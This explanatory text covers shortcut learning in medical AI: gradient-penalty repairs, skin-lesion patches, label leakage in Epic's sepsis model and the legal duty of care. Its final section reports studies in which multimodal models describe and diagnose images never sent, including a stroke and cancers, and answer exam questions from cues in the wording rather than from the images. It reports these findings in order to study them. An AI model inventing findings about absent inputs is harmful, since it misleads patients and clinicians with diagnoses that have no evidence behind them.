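A developer who finds that an image network relies on a false cue cannot remove the cue by deleting a single term. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcuts in these networks are not confined to a single layer either. Repairs that freeze or retrain particular layers therefore have to suit the dataset and the network design.

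In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed a method that changes the training instead. Ordinary training supplies questions and correct answers but no reasons, as Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*. Under the 2017 method, an expert marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for responding to them.

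### The penalty

Training adjusts a network's weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Here the loss has three parts:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- n counts the training examples, j the features of each example and k the possible classes.
- xₙⱼ is the value of feature j in example n.
- yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class.
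- Aₙⱼ is the expert's mask, with 1 where feature j should be irrelevant to example n and 0 elsewhere.
- ∂/∂xₙⱼ is the input gradient, the rate at which the quantity beside it changes when xₙⱼ changes slightly.
- θᵢ are the model's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the second and third parts count.

The first part is the prediction error, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. The second is the penalty for wrong reasons. The third is ordinary regularisation, which keeps the weights small and the model smooth. If the mask contains only zeros, the second part is zero and the model trains as it would without it.

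Logistic regression with two features shows how the penalty works. Let x₁ be a real sign of disease and x₂ a forbidden cue, with weights w₁ and w₂, and let p be the predicted probability of disease. The two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p, so the penalty is the square of the slope of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x₂. That slope is (1 − p)w₂ − p·w₂, or (1 − 2p)w₂. If w₂ is 2 and p is 0.9, the penalty is ((1 − 1.8) × 2)² = 2.56. Halving w₂ while p stays at 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.64.

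At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero for any weight, although the forbidden cue can easily change the decision. With w₂ = 2, raising x₂ by one unit moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. This gap matters little in logistic regression, because every patient shares the same w₂ and the penalty on confident cases will shrink it. A neural network can respond to the cue differently from one patient to the next, so it could keep using the cue in doubtful cases. A penalty on the slope of p itself, p(1 − p)w₂, would be largest at 0.5, but Ross and colleagues found that the logarithmic version worked better in practice.

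A developer normally chooses λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. That can pick the wrong value here, because the held-out data usually contain the same false cue, so a model can score well by using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but when λ₁ was far too high, the network's predictions were no better than guesses.

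### Decoy digits

In the clearest test, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the squares, their network scored 98% on the training pictures and 96% on the test pictures. Adding the false cue raised training accuracy to 99.6% but cut test accuracy to 55%. When they masked the squares during training, test accuracy returned to about 96%. Masks also worked on the combined iris and breast-cancer data, where the network became almost equally accurate with and without the iris measurements.

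An expert doesn't have to mark every example. On the toy images with two valid rules, moving the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

When nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues offer a variant called find-another-explanation. They train a network, mark the features it responded to most strongly, and train a second network with a penalty for responding to them. They then add the second network's strongest features to the mask and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. On the toy images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing because no third rule existed. On the decoy digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but the last networks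 sometimes began to use the grey squares again. The procedure produces several models that fit the data for different reasons, and an expert still has to decide which reason is sound.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to 19,372 photographs of benign skin lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant images do. An ordinary network learns to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

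The penalty uses contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and the contribution of everything else. Training then pushes the patch's contribution towards zero. Software divided each image into regions and selected those whose colour differed greatly from typical Caucasian skin, so nobody had to outline thousands of patches by hand. On a more varied group of patients, this rule might mark dark skin as irrelevant.

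The table shows the AUC and the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cancers and raises few false alarms.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
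| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The new penalty gave the best results, but simply leaving the images with patches out of training achieved about half of the improvement on images without patches. The gradient penalty made results worse. Rieger and colleagues infer that gradients are a poor way to control features made up of many pixels. But because memory was limited, they used small batches and tried few settings for that method, so the comparison is not quite even.

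The table has no score for the most dangerous case, a melanoma with a patch beside it. The collection contains no such image, so a developer would have to make some, perhaps by pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays.

Cues that have no fixed place in the image are harder to suppress. In another experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour during training and inverted the colours in the test. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both scored 0.2%, and the new penalty scored 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing.

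### Who bears the errors after the repair

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) repeats the skin experiment with a smaller network and reports accuracy for each group of images. The paper's own method, shown in the last row of the table, adds a second form of training to the gradient penalty.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer |
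|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| Perturbation and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The ordinary network wrongly classified 44% of the benign lesions without a patch as cancerous. It probably treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, which would also have helped it catch cancers, since none of them has a patch. Networks trained with the two older penalties raised fewer of these false alarms but missed 16 or 17 more cancers in every hundred. Average accuracy across cancers and benign lesions without a patch fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.2% with one penalty and 67.2% with the other, so the penalties mostly shifted errors from patients with benign lesions to patients with cancer. A developer could lower the cut-off to catch more cancers, but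 this would cause more false alarms. The newer method raised the average to 70.0% but still missed more cancers than the ordinary network.

### Satisfying the penalty while using the cue

A network can have a gradient penalty of zero and still depend on the cue. Suppose x measures how visible a patch is, from 0 (no patch) to 1 (fully visible), and every training image has x = 0 or x = 1. Suppose the patch adds 4(3x² − 2x³) to the log-odds that the lesion is benign. The slope of this curve is 24x(1 − x), which is zero at both ends, so the penalty is zero on every training image. Yet adding a fully visible patch multiplies the odds of "benign" by about 55.

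Heo and colleagues show the same problem in a small neural network, whose decision boundary did not depend on the cue near each training point but curved between them. They also prove that in a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, the prediction can still change with the cue even if its slope with respect to the cue is zero at every training point. A developer can prevent this only by smoothing the whole model heavily, which also weakens its response to real signs of disease.

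Another approach is to alter the masked region during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer. This directly addresses the network's reliance on the false cue. It works less well when the masked region is large, because there are too many possible alterations to try. Searching for the most harmful alteration also takes a lot of computing, and a less demanding technique that calculates its effect in advance suits only small networks.

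*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the steepest slope found near each training image. In the patch example, this method would find a slope of 4.5 a quarter of the way along the curve. On the skin images, accuracy for the worst-served group was 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with the 2017 penalty and 78.2% with the best of the paper's three variants. A different variant did best on the decoy digits, so a developer would have to compare the variants on their own task.

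Masks take a lot of work to make because someone has to draw them or write a reliable rule for drawing them. Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough, and that the quality of the masks matters more than their number. Other recent work tries to avoid masks. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) penalises a network's sensitivity only along the internal directions that line up with the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) flags a training example as suspect partly when learning from it would move the model away from what improves performance on separate validation examples. This comparison could easily miss a false cue that also appears in the validation examples.

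### Separating the disease from the patient's sex

Some repairs need only a label for the cue, such as the patient's sex, on each training image. Müller and Berens (2026) compared several of these repairs in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One medical task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, using training images they selected so that sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of cases. The other was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans where an artificial noise pattern matched the diagnosis equally often.

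The simplest repair they tried was rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often. Disentanglement changes the network itself. The network reduces each image to four numbers and uses two to predict the disease and two to predict the cue. The loss then includes a penalty for statistical dependence between the two pairs:

L = L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂)

L_class is the average prediction error on the two tasks. z₁ and z₂ are the two pairs of numbers, D measures how much one pair depends on the other, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Distance correlation and mutual information are two choices for D. The reversed test in the table uses images in which the link between cue and disease is reversed in 95% of cases.

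| Training | X-rays, standard test (AUC) | X-rays, reversed test (AUC) | Eye scans, reversed test (AUC) | X-ray training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 min |

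On the X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement and took two minutes on one graphics card. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation improved the results further. The standard eye-scan test would not have revealed a model's reliance on the artificial noise, because the test images lacked that noise and every method scored 0.98 or 0.99 on them.

Müller and Berens also checked whether the disease numbers still encoded the patient's sex. A simple classifier could predict sex from those numbers with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, compared with 50% for guessing. The two rebalanced models had almost the same AUC on the reversed test, so a developer who required that the numbers not encode sex at all would have rejected a model that performed nearly as well as the best.

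Rebalancing needs at least a few training images that break the pattern. Here they made up 5% of the total, but the COVID-19 collections had none, and the skin collection had no malignant lesions with a patch. A developer without such images must collect some or use another method.

The benchmark measures how well each method handles one cue that the researchers chose and labelled. They also set the match at 95%, and the methods generally helped less when the correlation in the training data was weaker. Müller and Berens warn that a network may rely on another false cue once training has suppressed the first.

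### When a constraint helps

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out mathematically when telling a model how to reason should improve its predictions. They measure the value of a constraint as

G = [Rₙ(H) − Rₙ(H_c)] + [err(h*) − err(h*_c)]

H is the set of all models that training could produce, and H_c contains only those that satisfy the constraint. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n examples. The last two terms are the error rates of the best model in H and the best model in H_c.

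The first bracket is the benefit of having fewer models to choose from, which makes training less likely to settle on one that fits the data by luck. This benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of labelled examples grows. The second bracket is the loss from excluding models, and it is zero or negative because the best model in the smaller set cannot beat the best model overall. A constraint therefore helps most when labelled data are scarce, and does harm when it rules out the good models.

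On the toy images, when Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But when they masked the corners and left the harder top-row rule, the network did worse with small training sets than it did without a mask.

These error rates assume that the model will be used on the same kind of cases it was trained on. In the skin collection the patch predicts a benign lesion, so with plenty of labelled images a mask over it could only lower the measured accuracy. The mask helps in a clinic where patches are unrelated to the diagnosis. A developer has to know something about that clinic to see that the mask is right, because images from the collection alone would be evidence against it.

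Masking is also limited because it can only train a network to ignore a feature, which is sometimes the wrong goal. Masking asthma in the pneumonia networks would at best have stopped them from lowering their risk estimates for asthmatic patients. It would not have made them raise those estimates, as a doctor would. In an experiment on predicting reoffending, Rieger and colleagues hid the defendants' race from a network. The network still wrongly classed as high-risk 44% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. When they trained the network to give race more weight, these rates fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

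A model that satisfies a constraint on the marked examples may still violate it on new ones. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the constraint carries over only if the marks follow a regular pattern, and that simple constraints are easier to learn. An instruction to ignore one column of a database is very simple. Hand-drawn outlines are less predictable, so a developer who uses them should test the model on new images with the cue altered.

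### Repairing known faults and looking for unknown ones

Nearly all of these repairs begin with a cue that somebody has already identified. This makes a duty to repair a known fault fairly easy to define, because the developer knows what to change, can estimate the cost and can test whether the change worked. In the X-ray benchmark the repair took a few minutes of computing, and for the skin images a developer could get part of the benefit by leaving some images out. A developer who knew about the patches and sold the unrepaired model would find it hard to argue that the precaution was too expensive. If the training data contain no counterexamples, the developer has to collect new images, which costs more, and it may then be reasonable to restrict the product's use instead.

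A reasonable repair would have to include testing the repaired model separately on each group of patients. A developer who applied a published penalty to the skin model and checked only whether false alarms had fallen could release a product that missed more cancers than before. Patients harmed as a result would have a complaint about the repair itself.

A court could not sensibly require a developer to find every false cue, because a search for unknown cues has no clear end. Find-another-explanation comes closest to such a search, but its experiments used small datasets, and the researchers had planted the second rule in most of them. A court could require checks that don't depend on suspecting a particular cue, such as listing where each class of images came from and testing the model at an outside hospital. It could also require a test for each cue already reported in published work on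 that kind of data.

The duty of care in negligence covers faults that a reasonable person in the developer's position ought to have known about, as well as those the developer knew about. This limits the advantage in court that a developer who never looked for faults would otherwise have over one who looked and found something. The patches have been described in print since at least 2019, so anyone who now trains a commercial model on the same skin images should treat the patches as a known fault.

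## A hospital sepsis alarm that followed the doctors' own suspicions

Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores patients' medical records, released a model in 2018 to warn hospital staff when a patient was developing sepsis. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. Unlike the research models that analysed X-rays and tumour slides, the Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of hospitals before any independent team published a test of it.

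The first version was a logistic regression that Epic had trained on records from three health care organisations. It gave each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, Emily Barey of Epic said the model used 50 inputs. They included laboratory results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders.

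### How Epic sold it

The model came as part of Epic's record software. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) cites the chief executive's figure that the software serves 54% of patients in the United States. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own documents and in data Epic had reported with customers. Barey also compared the model with SIRS, a simple checklist of signs such as fever and a fast pulse. In Epic's analysis, the model found about 10% more septic patients in time than SIRS did and raised alerts for 27% fewer patients.

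The news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives to adopt its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. By 2021, the sepsis model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

### The first independent test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes for 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They counted only scores from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis and found an AUC of 0.63.

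At the hospital's threshold of six, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Singh said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if they responded to every alert, they would have to make 109 examinations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Staff who receive so many false alarms tend to start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

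The study also measured how often the model found patients whom the doctors had overlooked. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 patients who set off an alert. Most of the other septic patients it flagged were already getting prompt treatment.

Epic replied that the model was meant to catch patients like those 183, and that it would probably have caught them in live use. A spokesperson told TechTarget (*Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*) that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net". A higher threshold cuts false alarms but misses more cases, and it cannot improve the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

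Singh's explanation was that Epic had trained the model on the wrong target. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but hospitals wanted it to find cases that doctors had not recognised.

### Stopping the clock before the doctor acts

A second Michigan team that included Singh tested this idea directly. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They looked up when clinicians had first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which tests for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at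 least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 2:20 the model calculates a new score that includes the order, and the score passes the alert threshold. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:55. A test that counts every score before 2:55 credits the model with a warning 35 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

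They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off and moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first of the four orders, if earlier | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

About 5% of patients had sepsis, so picking patients at random would have done as well as the model did before the first order. With a separate time cut-off for each kind of order, the AUC was 0.61 before fluids and 0.53 before blood cultures. Doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so it makes sense that the model did badly without the information that followed one.

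The fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 is not all due to leakage, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about the patient. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, against 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of the fall for Epic's model came from having to predict earlier. The scoring method may also have lowered the figures a little. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five, so those without it could have had more chances to reach a high score.

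Removing the orders from the inputs and scoring the same patients again would directly test whether the model relied on them. Kamran and colleagues did not report doing this, and they offer the antibiotic input as a hypothesis for the poor results. Whatever the cause, they found that the model at this hospital could not pick out septic patients before the doctors had begun to act.

An antibiotic order is a causally illegitimate feature in an early-warning model because the patients who most need the warning are those with no antibiotic order.

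### Results in the model's favour

Epic answered the second study with results from other hospitals. Its spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, cited antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis. The best evidence in the model's favour is a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system. Patients whose clinicians could see the warning received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

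Such a trial measures what happens to patients, which matters more than an AUC. But MetroHealth tested the warning together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who responded to it. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion gives that doctor no new information, but it could still bring in a pharmacist sooner. Performance also varied between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes. The Hospitalist describes a study, partly funded by a company that makes sepsis tests, in which the model made little difference to how soon emergency patients got antibiotics.

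### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents in which Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The documents also show that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

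*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It also used an early cut-off, this time at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last column of the table uses the threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before first order | Median warning before first order | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
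|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. Its accuracy hardly fell at the early cut-off, which is good evidence that it depends on doctors' decisions much less than the first version did. It still uses some of those decisions, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and Tasi, 2026) lists medication administration and procedures among its inputs.

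These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 so that an infection counted only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected was therefore not counted as a missed case. The alerts were also live, so they could have prompted the orders that later defined a case, although sepsis rates did not rise after the switch. The researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

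False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 using every score separately. The 0.62 is closer to the performance a nurse gets when looking at one score at one moment.

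The formal criteria can also be met well after a competent doctor would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports that 153 clinicians, shown eight real cases, would on average have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model can therefore flag sepsis hours before the definition is met without telling the doctor anything new.

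### What a careful developer would have checked

The early cut-off requires the model's scores, the times of the doctors' orders and the times when patients met the sepsis criteria. Epic had hospital records from the three organisations that supplied its training data, and it must have had the times of clinicians' interventions because it used them to define the start of sepsis. It could have run the test before release without recruiting patients. The main expense would have been staff time, since analysts and engineers at Michigan had to check by hand that the extracted orders were accurate. Epic could also have trained a second model without the order inputs and compared the two, which takes little work for a logistic regression.

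Epic's best defence is industry custom. Kamran and colleagues write that nobody had previously studied the accuracy of sepsis predictions made before treatment, so in 2018 Epic was not skipping a check that its competitors routinely made. The papers they cite on label leakage date from 2019 and 2020. A court might well excuse the first release on that ground, but it could instead find that anyone designing an early warning for doctors could have seen the danger in the list of inputs, since an antibiotic order suggests that the doctor already suspects infection.

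Hospitals could have run the test too. They had their own patients' scores and orders, and Epic says that the full formula and inputs were available to their administrators. How far a hospital must check what it buys is a separate question, but the first Michigan study, an external validation, shows that a hospital with its own data scientists could find that the model performed far below Epic's figures. Showing how little the model added to what doctors already knew required the earlier cut-off.

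A doctor at the bedside had much less chance of noticing. A doctor who ordered antibiotics and then received an alert might have thought the alert was late, but could not tell from a score between 0 and 100 whether the order had raised the score. When the model missed a patient, the doctor had no alert to question. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of scores with the times of the orders.

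None of these studies and news reports mentions a lawsuit or a regulator's action over the model. That is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* explains, no rule requires central reporting when faulty AI deprives a patient of proper care. Causation would also be hard to prove in a lawsuit. If the alarm did not go off and the doctor suspected nothing, the patient was usually no worse off than in a hospital without an alarm. The family would have to show that staff had become less watchful because they trusted the model, or that a properly tested model would have raised the alarm in time.

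Ignorance has become a weaker defence since the two Michigan studies appeared. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the alarm, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. By then, anyone responsible for the first version could have read that, at one large hospital, it had done no better than chance before doctors acted.

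## General-purpose models that answer medical image questions without the image

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies sell general-purpose models that accept an image and a written question on almost any subject, including medicine, whereas Epic built its sepsis alarm for a single task. Outside researchers can usually send a model an input and read its answer, but they cannot see its weights. They therefore cannot attach probes to its layers, compute an attribution map from its gradients or retrain it without a suspect cue.

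The input-removal test doesn't require that access. The tester withholds an input that the task requires, here the image, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, the answer came from the text, something the model learned in training, or luck. In an image-swap test, the tester replaces the image with one that calls for a different answer and checks whether the model's answer changes.

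Researchers knew of this problem before today's models existed. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), researchers rebuilt sets of image questions in 2017 and 2018 because models could answer many of the questions from the wording alone, and a 2024 audit found the same problem in popular newer sets.

### Exam questions with the pictures taken out

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on medical benchmarks, using 743 questions from NEJM and 1,141 from JAMA. Each question gives a short case history, one or more images and a list of possible answers. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20% on those. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

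| Model | NEJM, with and without images | JAMA, with and without images | 175 image-dependent questions, with and without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

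Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on NEJM but by less than four on JAMA. The small drop on JAMA is not necessarily a fault, because a patient's age, symptoms and test results often indicate the diagnosis, and a doctor would use them too. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text. The illegitimate cues are those that exist only in an exam, such as the order of the options or the choice of wrong answers.

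The 175 image-dependent questions are better evidence of such cues. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, which is what a model would score if it could infer the answer to 22% of the questions from the text and guessed the rest. GPT-4o had the lowest score in the table, far below chance, because it often refused to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing.

Gu and colleagues then changed the answer options to find out where the extra correct answers came from. Shuffling the options cut GPT-5's score without images to 32.0%, and replacing all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions cut it to 20.0%, the level of chance. With the image, the same replacement raised the score to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. If GPT-5 had memorised the published answers, it should still have picked the right one among irrelevant options. It seems instead to have relied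 on how the exam's writers had grouped the options.

In the image-swap test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers conclude that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, although they concede that the new images may have been harder to read.

The same two figures show that GPT-5 did use the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer before and after the swap, so it could not be right both times on any question, and its two scores could total at most 100%. GPT-5's scores total 135%, so the swap changed its answer on at least 35% of the questions.

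### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer questions about images they have not been given. The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without any image. They used GPT-5 to judge the answers, counting an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, these models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

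Some of these answers could do harm. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke when asked about a brain scan that was not attached. The researchers also asked it for a diagnosis 200 times in each of five medical fields, and it named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a model could report a cancer without evidence. The companies' own chat apps detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, but not when the message included a statement that it had one attachment.

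Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated a mirage score for each pair:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

The models' mirage scores averaged between 70% and 80%, but this measure doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing gets half of those right, so a model that scored 70% with the images would have a mirage score of 71% even if it learned nothing from the text. Subtracting chance accuracy from the accuracies with and without images gives a fairer figure, and lowers GPT-5's score on the 175 image-dependent questions from 57% to 38%.

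In the paper's most striking result, a small language model that cannot process images beat all the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions. It also outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the images removed, then tested on questions it had not seen. It has 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while some of the models it was compared with have hundreds of billions.

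The small model was trained on questions from the benchmark, so its comparison with the frontier models was uneven. The experiment still shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions. A high ReXVQA score is therefore weak evidence that a developer took due care. But the experiment does not show that the frontier models relied on the same patterns in the wording when they had the X-rays.

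### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1, the only model they tested this way, scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored lower in 23 subjects and higher in five.

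One proposed explanation is that a model answering as though it had an image may draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. Gemini 3 Pro's results support this, since it scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. But the instruction to guess also asked GPT-5.1 to write down its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than whether they said the image was missing. Whatever the explanation, a developer who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

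Their proposed remedy, B-Clean, runs every model under comparison without images and gives no warning. It then deletes each question that any of them answered correctly and compares the models, with images, on the rest. Asadi and colleagues applied it to three models:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 before | GPT-5.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% | 15.4% |
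| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% | 67.1% |

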